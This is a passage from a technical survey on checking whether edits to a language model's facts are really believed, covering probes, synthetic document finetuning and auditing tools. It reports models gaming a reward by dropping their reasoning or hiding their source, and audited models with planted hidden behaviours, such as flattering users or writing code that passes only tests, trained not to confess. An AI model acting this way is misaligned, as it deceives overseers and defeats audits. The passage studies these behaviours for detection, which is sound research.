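2. Train a linear probe to separate true from false statements on the other 59, using hidden states from layer 15.
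3. Check how the probe classifies the topic it hasn't seen.
4. Repeat this for each topic.

A probe trained on statements about the Eiffel Tower could learn just that "Rome" goes with "false" in those statements. Leaving the tower out of the training topics prevents this. The probe can then succeed only if the tower's implanted location differs from true facts in the same way the other implanted falsehoods do.

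The 20 implanted true facts serve as a further control. Without them, a probe could classify every implanted statement as false by detecting that the model had recently been trained on it. That shortcut would give wrong answers for a third of the topics when the true facts are in the training set.

The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. Among the SDF facts, they missed every event after the cutoff and three of the five events before it. When the researchers removed the implanted true facts from the training set, the probes found more of the events before the cutoff, but still not all. SDF therefore leaves some trace of the training itself, separate from any sign of falsehood.

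An invented example shows how both kinds of probe can be right about the same hidden states. Suppose that a hidden state has two numbers, with these averages:

| Statements | Average hidden state | Standard probe, weights (1, 0) | Adversarial probe, weights (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary true | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary false | (−4, 0) | −4 | −4 |
| Implanted false | (3, 3) | 3 | −3 |
| Implanted true | (4, 1) | 4 | 2 |

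With a threshold of zero, the standard probe classifies the implanted falsehoods as true. The adversarial probe uses the second number to classify them as false, while still classifying everything else correctly. But the second number need not mean that the model doubts the statement.

### Why a detectable difference is not disbelief

Slocum and colleagues compared the adversarial probe's direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder to find out what the probe had picked up. Some of the closest matches responded to false claims or conspiracy theories, as expected. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to things that are normal and conventional. The researchers attributed the matches for normal and conventional things to the training documents, which used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. A model could learn from such wording that a fact is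 surprising and still treat the fact as true.

The implanted true facts control for recent training but maybe not for this difference in wording. A causal test could help. If steering along the probe's direction made the model reject "Rome" and the random controls did not, the difference the probe detects would look more like disbelief.

Escaping the probe does not prove belief either. The probe was linear, used one layer, and was trained on only 60 topics. Events after the cutoff are also an easy case, because the model never learned what really happened, so the false version contradicts no stored fact. The three events from before the cutoff that escaped are better evidence. Slocum and colleagues take a high error rate from these probes to suggest genuine belief, which is reasonable only alongside the other tests.

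The debate results and the adversarial probe results also come from different models. The debates used a 70-billion-parameter model that held one false fact at a time, while the probed model had 8 billion parameters and held 40 new facts. The facts that survived debate in the larger model might be represented differently from those probed in the smaller one.

### Side effects of the documents

SDF can also change answers to questions unrelated to the fact. One model, trained on false claims about the approval of a drug for ALS, a neurological disease, cited the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. The tag and the ordinary web pages reduced such mentions but didn't eliminate them. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted one.

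The same overemphasis appears in the hidden states. Slocum and colleagues ran a small model on unrelated web text before and after SDF without those precautions, and averaged the change in its hidden states. When they decoded this average with Patchscopes, many of the top words were about the implanted fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on fewer documents or adding more unrelated text reduces this overemphasis, but that both changes also affect how well the model adopts the false fact.

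Sutradhar and Roger found a broader kind of damage. They asked models whether invented things, such as the "Ondari River", were real or fictional. The original Qwen3-8B gave "real" an average probability of 0.008. Across 25 models, each trained with SDF on a different false fact, the average was 0.343. Confidence in real things hardly changed. A locality test limited to other Paris landmarks would miss this damage. It isn't clear whether mixing in ordinary web pages would prevent it.

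### One model for any fact in a tag

SDF needs a new training run for each set of facts. To avoid this, Sutradhar and Roger developed prompt-conditioned SDF, which trains one model to accept whatever fact appears inside a special tag in its system prompt. Each training document follows a tag containing the fact it describes. For a set of facts $F$, with documents $D_f$ about each fact $f$, the loss is

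$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{f\in F}\;\sum_{d\in D_f}\;\sum_{t}\log P(d_t \mid \text{tag}(f), d_{<t})$$

where $d_t$ is token $t$ of the document. Every document agrees with its tag, so over thousands of facts the model can learn a general rule of treating the tag's contents as true. To test the rule, the researchers put facts in the tag that the model had never seen in training.

They added documents about true facts so the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. They also included ordinary questions with an empty tag, no tag, or an irrelevant tag, each paired with the original model's answer. Without this extra material, the model drifted from its normal behaviour and started mentioning the tag.

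Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses in which the model acts on the fact and never names the tag or the prompt as the source, even in its reasoning. An answer such as "according to the provided facts, the tower is in Rome" counts as a failure. The rate keeps ambiguous answers in the total, unlike the scores of Slocum and colleagues.

On simple questions about unseen facts, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase in training facts after that added about 0.1. The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the test easier. On false statements from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000.

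On questions about consequences and rough estimates, prompt-conditioned SDF came close to ordinary SDF, except on events after the cutoff. In practical tasks such as debugging code, the trained model cited the prompt far more often. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the fact in about 90% of responses. It did so without citing the prompt in 20% of responses or fewer, so the method mostly taught that model to obey the tag.

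The trained model was also less likely than models trained with ordinary SDF to keep asserting the false facts when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger asked about each fact, then asked whether the model was sure, and finally said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The trained model asserted the false fact throughout in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

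### Looking for signs of disbelief

Sutradhar and Roger checked for hidden doubt by counting, at each position and layer, how many of the top ten words in the Jacobian lens readout expressed falsity in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count in layers 16 to 28, just after the model has read the whole tag.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Average count |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
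| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | Another model's false fact | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False, unseen in training | 0.013 |

After prompt-conditioned SDF, the readout for false facts is almost the same as for true ones. Sutradhar and Roger also fitted a new lens to each trained model, in case training had changed the hidden states too much for a lens fitted to the original model to work, and got the same result.

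Still, these counts are weaker evidence of belief than they look. Training lowered the count from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34 for a separate set of false statements, which were placed in the system prompt without the tag. Some of the drop therefore reflects a general change in how the model reads its system prompt. A fact's count also did not predict whether the model would hold it under challenge. Across 80 facts, the correlation was 0.03, and the count separated facts the model sometimes held from those it never held with an AUC of 0.47, slightly below chance. The model can therefore soon abandon a fact even when its count is near zero.

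### Training against the test

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the tag. A response received a reward of 1 if it acted on the fact and never named the tag or system prompt as the source, and 0 otherwise. After this training, the model held the fact to the end in 55% of conversations, up from 47%, and on some other tests the belief rate matched that of ordinary SDF.

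But this reward is almost the same as the belief rate. A model can raise both by treating the fact as its own knowledge, or by still following the tag without saying so. Before this training, a model's failure to mention the tag was some evidence that it wasn't just following instructions. Afterwards, it is much weaker evidence, because the researchers had rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag. Sutradhar and Roger warn of this themselves.

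The failed attempts show how easily a model can earn the reward without genuine belief. In one run, the model almost stopped reasoning and reached a perfect belief rate. With a minimum length for the reasoning, 17% of the responses that earned the reward still didn't show genuine belief. The final version was more careful and was tested on questions that differed from the training questions, but new questions don't help much if the judge applies the same standard as in training.

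The challenge test and the lens readout are more informative here because neither was part of the reward. After reinforcement learning, facts with more falsity words in the lens readout were less likely to survive the challenge, with a correlation of −0.37 and an AUC of 0.79. The lens may therefore detect some doubt that the belief rate misses. Training the model to lower the lens readout as well would weaken that evidence in the same way.

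### Interpreting the results for the Eiffel Tower

Suppose someone has edited a model, and it now answers "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. The unedited model answers "Paris" on all the tests, and both models place the Louvre in Paris. The table lists some combinations of results and the conclusion each would support.

| Indirect tasks | Under challenge | Standard probe on "Rome" | Adversarial probe | Verdict |
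|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | Either result | Either result | The edit changed an answer but not the fact behind it |
| Rome | Paris | True | Detects the edit | The model uses the new fact but can still fall back on the old one |
| Rome | Rome in debate, Paris when looking for errors | True | Detects the edit | The model holds the fact only in some settings |
| Rome | Rome | False | Detects the edit | The model may be pretending, or the probe may not work on the edited model |
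| Rome | Rome | True | Detects the edit | The model behaves as though it holds the fact, and the difference inside it needs explaining |
| Rome | Rome | True | Misses the edit | The evidence that the model holds the fact is as strong as these tests can make it |

Based on the results of Slocum and colleagues, AlphaEdit would most likely produce the first pattern and a persuasive prompt the second. Even SDF might reach only the third, because the tower's location is among the best-known facts in the training data and would be harder to change than that of a less famous building.

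If the standard probe rejects "Rome" while the model's behaviour supports it, the tester should first check the probe on true facts implanted in the same way. If it rejects those too, the probe is at fault. If it accepts them, a task in which the wrong city would cause harm can help reveal whether the model is pretending. For example, the tester could ask where to send an ambulance for someone who has collapsed at the foot of the tower.

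When the adversarial probe detects the edit to the tower's location but every other test supports "Rome", the tester can remove words of surprise from the training documents and repeat the edit. If the probe no longer detects the edit, the wording probably caused the original difference. If it still does, the next step is the causal test.

The tester should choose the edit's settings using one group of tests and keep the others for the final check. Slocum and colleagues picked each system prompt by its score on one of their own belief tests, which gave prompting its best chance on that test. That makes the prompts' failure in debate more convincing and their success on similar questions less convincing.

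## What a common toolkit needs

A tester currently has to combine several software packages to follow one fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, from the first question to a finished edit. Each package has its own data format and scores, so results are hard to compare across packages. A common toolkit would have to meet six requirements, each to prevent a known kind of failure.

### Six requirements

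1. Each fact needs one specification. It lists the fact triple, the alternative object, several wordings, the consequences that should change and the neighbouring facts that should not. Without it, an edit can pass because nobody asked which river flows past the tower.
2. The model's answers, its answer margins and any probe need the same test items and the same score. Ye and colleagues compared a probe's average score with a model's accuracy, and the two numbers measure different things. The pairwise score $K$ would work for all three readouts, because each can rank the same list of answers.
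3. Every readout needs a control. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, trained probes on sentences such as "Sarah walked because" to predict whether "he" or "she" comes next. The probes were 100% accurate at almost every layer and token of Pythia-6.9B. Trained swaps, which test whether the model uses the information, worked in far fewer places.
4. Every edit needs a declared scope, duration and way of undoing it. Someone who finds the tower in Rome a year later has to know whether to delete a system prompt, switch off a steering vector or restore old weights.
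5. Readouts that serve as tests must stay out of training. When Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for not naming the tag as its source, its silence about the tag became much weaker evidence of belief.
6. The toolkit needs a log of edits, in order, with the software version. In November 2024, the developers of EasyEdit, a package for editing facts, revised published results after fixing bugs in their versions of ROME and MEMIT.

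The order matters because later edits can depend on earlier ones. In the two-dimensional ROME example, the edit to the tower also shifts the output for the Louvre's key from $(1, 1)$ to $(4, 1)$. Suppose a second edit repairs the Louvre without disturbing the tower:

$$\Delta_2 = \begin{pmatrix}-6 & 3\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_2\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-3\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_2\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

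If the tester subtracts only the first edit, the tower's output returns to Paris, but the repair remains and moves the Louvre's output to $(-2, 1)$. It is safer to restore the weights saved before the first edit and recalculate any later edits still needed.

### What existing software covers

TransformerLens, NNsight and pyvene come from research on hidden states. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) explains that earlier versions of TransformerLens rebuilt each model inside the library. The new version wraps the original model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the calls for saving hidden states and changing them during a run.

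The new version also leaves a model's weights as published, whereas the old one adjusted and centred them by default. That can change the hidden states, so a probe fitted with the old version may score differently with the new one. This is another reason to log the software version.

NNsight lets a tester read or change a model's hidden states, gradients and weights in ordinary Python code. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) store each experiment as a graph in a text format that suits version control. Researchers can send the graph to NDIF, a shared server that runs models too large for their own machines. The paper's survey of research on model internals shows the need for such a server. Of the surveyed papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test.

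The current nnsight documentation uses the Eiffel Tower as its example. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but it continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "the middle of". So even this demonstration would need a specification with more than one wording.

The pyvene library can collect hidden states for a probe, swap them between runs, and train those swaps. It saves each intervention as a configuration that other researchers can load. Wu and colleagues used it to reproduce Meng and colleagues' causal tracing in about 20 lines of code.

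EasyEdit comes closest to a specification. Its record for a fact can hold the prompt, a rewording of the prompt, the old and new answers, questions about the consequences of the change, and questions about unrelated facts. *EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion package that changes a model only while it runs, through prompts or steering vectors, and includes a library of ready-made vectors.

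| Package | What it reads | What it changes | What it evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 3.0 | Hidden states | Hidden states during a run | Left to the tester |
| NNsight | Hidden states, gradients, weights | Hidden states and weights | Left to the tester |
| pyvene | Hidden states | Hidden states, including trained swaps | Left to the tester |
| EasyEdit | Answers before and after an edit | Weights, added modules, prompts | The new fact, rewordings, consequences, unrelated facts |
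| EasyEdit2 | Hidden states, to compute steering vectors | Prompts and hidden states | Generated text, using rules, classifiers or a language model |

EasyEdit's results show why a common toolkit needs to use the same test items every time. Its documentation gives two tables for Llama-2-7B on data called ZsRE. ROME's locality is 99.6% in one and 53.7% in the other, and SERAC's is 100% and 30.2%. The prompts about unrelated facts, which are used to measure locality, probably differ between the tables, but a reader who saw only one table would judge either method very differently depending on which one it was.

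The score can also be misleading. EasyEdit measures locality as the share of output tokens that stay the same after an edit. If a model used to place the Louvre "in the city of Paris" and now places it "in the city of Rome", four of the five words are unchanged, so locality is 80% if each word is one token, even though the answer is now wrong. The same answer could count as a failure under CounterFact's measure, which compares the probabilities of the two cities.

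Undoing edits is only partly solved. EasyEdit can revert a single edit in a sequence with a one-line command, but only for GRACE. It also asks contributors to have new methods return the original values of any weights they change, so that a tester can restore them. The developers have not yet added a planned component for causal analysis.

Judging by their papers and documentation, none of the five packages runs one specification through answers, margins and probes with a control for each, and none stops a tester from training on a readout and later using it as a test. Combining EasyEdit's records with NNsight's stored experiments would cover much of the first and last requirements. The rest mostly requires agreement on scores and controls.

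### The best method for reading may not be the best for changing

In a common toolkit, probe accuracy would often be a poor basis for choosing an editing method. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well methods detect concepts and how well they edit the model's use of them, using 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. For each concept, it used 144 labelled texts for training and about 72 to test detection. Some test texts used a related word in a different sense.

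For the steering test, each method had to bring the concept into the model's responses to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a fluent text about the bridge that ignores the instruction gets a 0. The researchers picked each steering strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

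| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word-counting classifier | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

(For detection, "prompt" means asking a separate language model to judge the text.)

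The probe and the difference of means were equally good at detection, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. In the two autoencoder rows, choosing features by how well they detected the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. The word-counting classifier scored 0.914 without any hidden states, so we can learn little from the probe's 0.940 about what those states add.

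These tests measured how well each method brings a topic into a text, not how well it replaces a fact, and both models are small. The ranking also depends on the test. Xu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B towards positive sentiment and raised the share of positive outputs from 59.4% to 72.8%, compared with 67.0% for an automatically written prompt. But they scored only sentiment and fluency, not instruction following, which Wu and colleagues found got worse with stronger steering.

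Sparse autoencoders may also work better than their AxBench scores suggest. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to select and label the features, and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, which trains low-rank adapters. Poor labels therefore partly explain the earlier result. Reading and changing still need separate tests.

### Looking for a change nobody has described

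The tester in the Eiffel Tower case knows which fact to check, but someone examining another developer's model may not know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured which tools help in that situation.

They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with synthetic documents or with example conversations, and used two kinds of further training to make the models less likely to admit to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

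With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools had a second language model write many varied inputs and return all the responses. These tools raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The same techniques without the second model did no better than chat.

Tools that read or change hidden states were less useful. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points compared with chat. Steering towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

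The internal tools did help with some behaviours. For one model that opposed AI regulation, adding a sparse autoencoder increased success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16, and activation oracles increased it to 14. Two of the tools that generated varied inputs reached 15.

The agent was part of the problem, since it often left useful tools unused and failed to turn evidence into the right guess. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to write code that worked only on the test cases. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and programming. These results therefore measure the agent and the tool together. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffold, the software that helps the agent use a tool, may matter less as agents improve.

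The benchmark results also support keeping tests out of training. After being trained not to confess, the models admitted to their behaviours far less often but still showed them. The tools' average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although the researchers had also planted the behaviours differently in those groups.

### What each level of access allows

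How much of this a tester can do depends on what the developer makes available.

| Access | What the tester can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Vary the wording, ask about consequences, challenge the answer, try an in-context edit | How close the model was to another answer |
| Output probabilities | Calculate margins and fit a new threshold | Whether hidden states contain more than the output |
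| Hidden states | Train probes; with permission to change the states, also swap, erase and steer | Whether a lasting edit would work |
| Weights | Edit and train the model, compare copies, undo changes | Consequences that nobody tests |

Most commercial services return text and sometimes probabilities, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that they don't return hidden states or gradients. Outsiders can still run most of the behavioural tests, and AuditBench suggests that varied questions are often the best tool.

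Repeated sampling can partly make up for missing probabilities. If an event never occurs in $n$ independent samples, its probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Suppose a model answers "Paris" in all 100 samples. The probability of any other answer is then below about 3%, so the margin over Rome is at least

$$\log\frac{0.97}{0.03} \approx 3.5$$

This works only if the service samples from the model's unaltered probabilities.

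An outsider can't tell from text alone whether a new answer comes from changed weights or from a system prompt the developer added. Access to a training service isn't enough to tell either. In 2024, EasyEdit could edit the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's training service, which returned the new model's name but not its weights. The tester could go back to the old model, but couldn't inspect the change in the weights or subtract it.

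A developer could close some of this gap without releasing weights by running experiments for outsiders, as NDIF does for open models. Outsiders would send a specification and a description of the probe, and get back scores. They would still have to trust that the developer ran the experiment on the same model that customers use.

### The Eiffel Tower from first query to verified edit

Suppose a researcher wants a copy of an open model to plan trips as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. The copy has to do this for several months without a special prompt. The readings below are invented.

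1. **Write the specification.** The tester writes down (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris), the new object "Rome", and ten wordings. They add 100 questions about consequences, such as travel times, and 100 about facts that should stay the same, such as the tower's height and the Louvre's location. Half of each set goes aside for step 8. To pass, an edit must get at least 40 of 50 consequences right and change no more than 3 of 50 other answers. If the tester can't decide whether an answer should change, they settle it now or drop the question.
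2. **Question the unedited model.** The average margin between Paris and Rome is 1.81 for the real tower and 0.10 for an invented one. The model evidently holds the old fact, so the tester goes on. If the two margins had been similar, they would first have used the three diagnoses to find out whether the fact was missing or only hard to bring out.
3. **Fit a probe to other landmarks.** Its AUC is 0.93 on landmarks it hasn't seen, compared with 0.55 for a classifier that sees only the words. It ranks Paris above Rome for all five wordings, including the one where the model's output favoured Rome. The tester keeps the probe. If the word classifier had done as well, they would have dropped it.
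4. **Check causal use.** Replacing the hidden state at "Tower" with the one from "Colosseum" lowers the margin on the first wording from 3.56 to −2.80. Steering along the probe's direction lowers it to 0.90, and a random vector with the same side effects lowers it only to 3.41. The model therefore seems to use what the probe reads. If only the swap had worked, the tester would treat later probe readings as weak evidence.
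5. **Try the new fact in the prompt.** With worked examples, the average margin is −2.6. The model gets 44 of 50 consequences right and changes 3 of 50 other answers. For a single demonstration, the tester would stop here. Since the copy has to work without the prompt, they continue.
6. **Try a small weight edit.** The tester saves the original weights, starts the log and applies ROME to a copy. The average margin falls to −3.0 and only 2 other answers change, but just 11 of 50 consequences are right. The edit fails. The tester restores the saved weights and repeats step 2 to confirm that the margin is back to 1.81.
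7. **Train on synthetic documents.** The average margin is now −3.4, with 43 of 50 consequences right and 3 other answers changed, so the edit passes. If it had failed, the tester would have allowed one more attempt with more varied documents, then gone back to using a prompt.
8. **Run the final check.** On the reserved questions, the model gets 41 of 50 consequences right and changes 3 other answers. The probe from step 3 and a retrained one both rank Rome first. In the belief-depth tests, the model keeps to Rome in 17 of 20 debates but names Paris in 12 of 20 tasks that ask it to find errors in a text. The adversarial probe needs many implanted facts, so the tester leaves it out.
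9. **Stop and record the result.** The edit is good enough for planning trips, even when a user objects, but not for checking texts. The log states this limit, who may use the copy, when to delete it and where to find the original weights. The tester does not train the model on the error-finding tasks to improve the result, because they serve as a test.

If the final check had failed, the tester would have needed new reserved questions for the next attempt, because the old ones would no longer have been a fair test once the tester had seen the results. The tester should also repeat the first set of questions after any later edit to the same copy.

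### Are facts separate enough to test one at a time?

The main objection to such a toolkit is that a model's facts are not separate items, so no list of tests for one fact can be complete. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, maps, train journeys and the history of the 1889 World's Fair would be different, and each of those changes would have further consequences. The triple doesn't determine these consequences either, because a tower built in Rome and a tower moved there from Paris have the same location but different histories.

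A model also uses the same weights for many facts, so an edit can change answers that nobody would think to check. For example, the models that Sutradhar and Roger trained became more likely to say that invented things were real.

The best reply is to accept that the tests are incomplete and still use them. A specification can show that an edit has failed and make success more credible, but it can't prove that every consequence follows. To check for unexpected damage, the tester can add random questions from a wide range of subjects, including invented ones. If none of 300 answers gets worse, the rate of damage is probably below 1% for questions of that kind, by the same $3/n$ rule. It could still be higher for kinds of questions that are missing from the pool.

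Facts also depend on each other to very different degrees. A single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL reduced locality only slightly, even for the closely related subjects in CounterFact. If every fact depended equally on every other, the edit should have done far more damage. Testing facts one at a time is therefore a reasonable approximation for facts like a landmark's location, but a poor one for a law of physics.

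When facts are closely connected, one specification can cover a group of them, as the descriptions for synthetic documents already do. Two testers may still choose different consequences to test and reach different verdicts on the same model. They can resolve the disagreement only if both publish their specifications with their scores.
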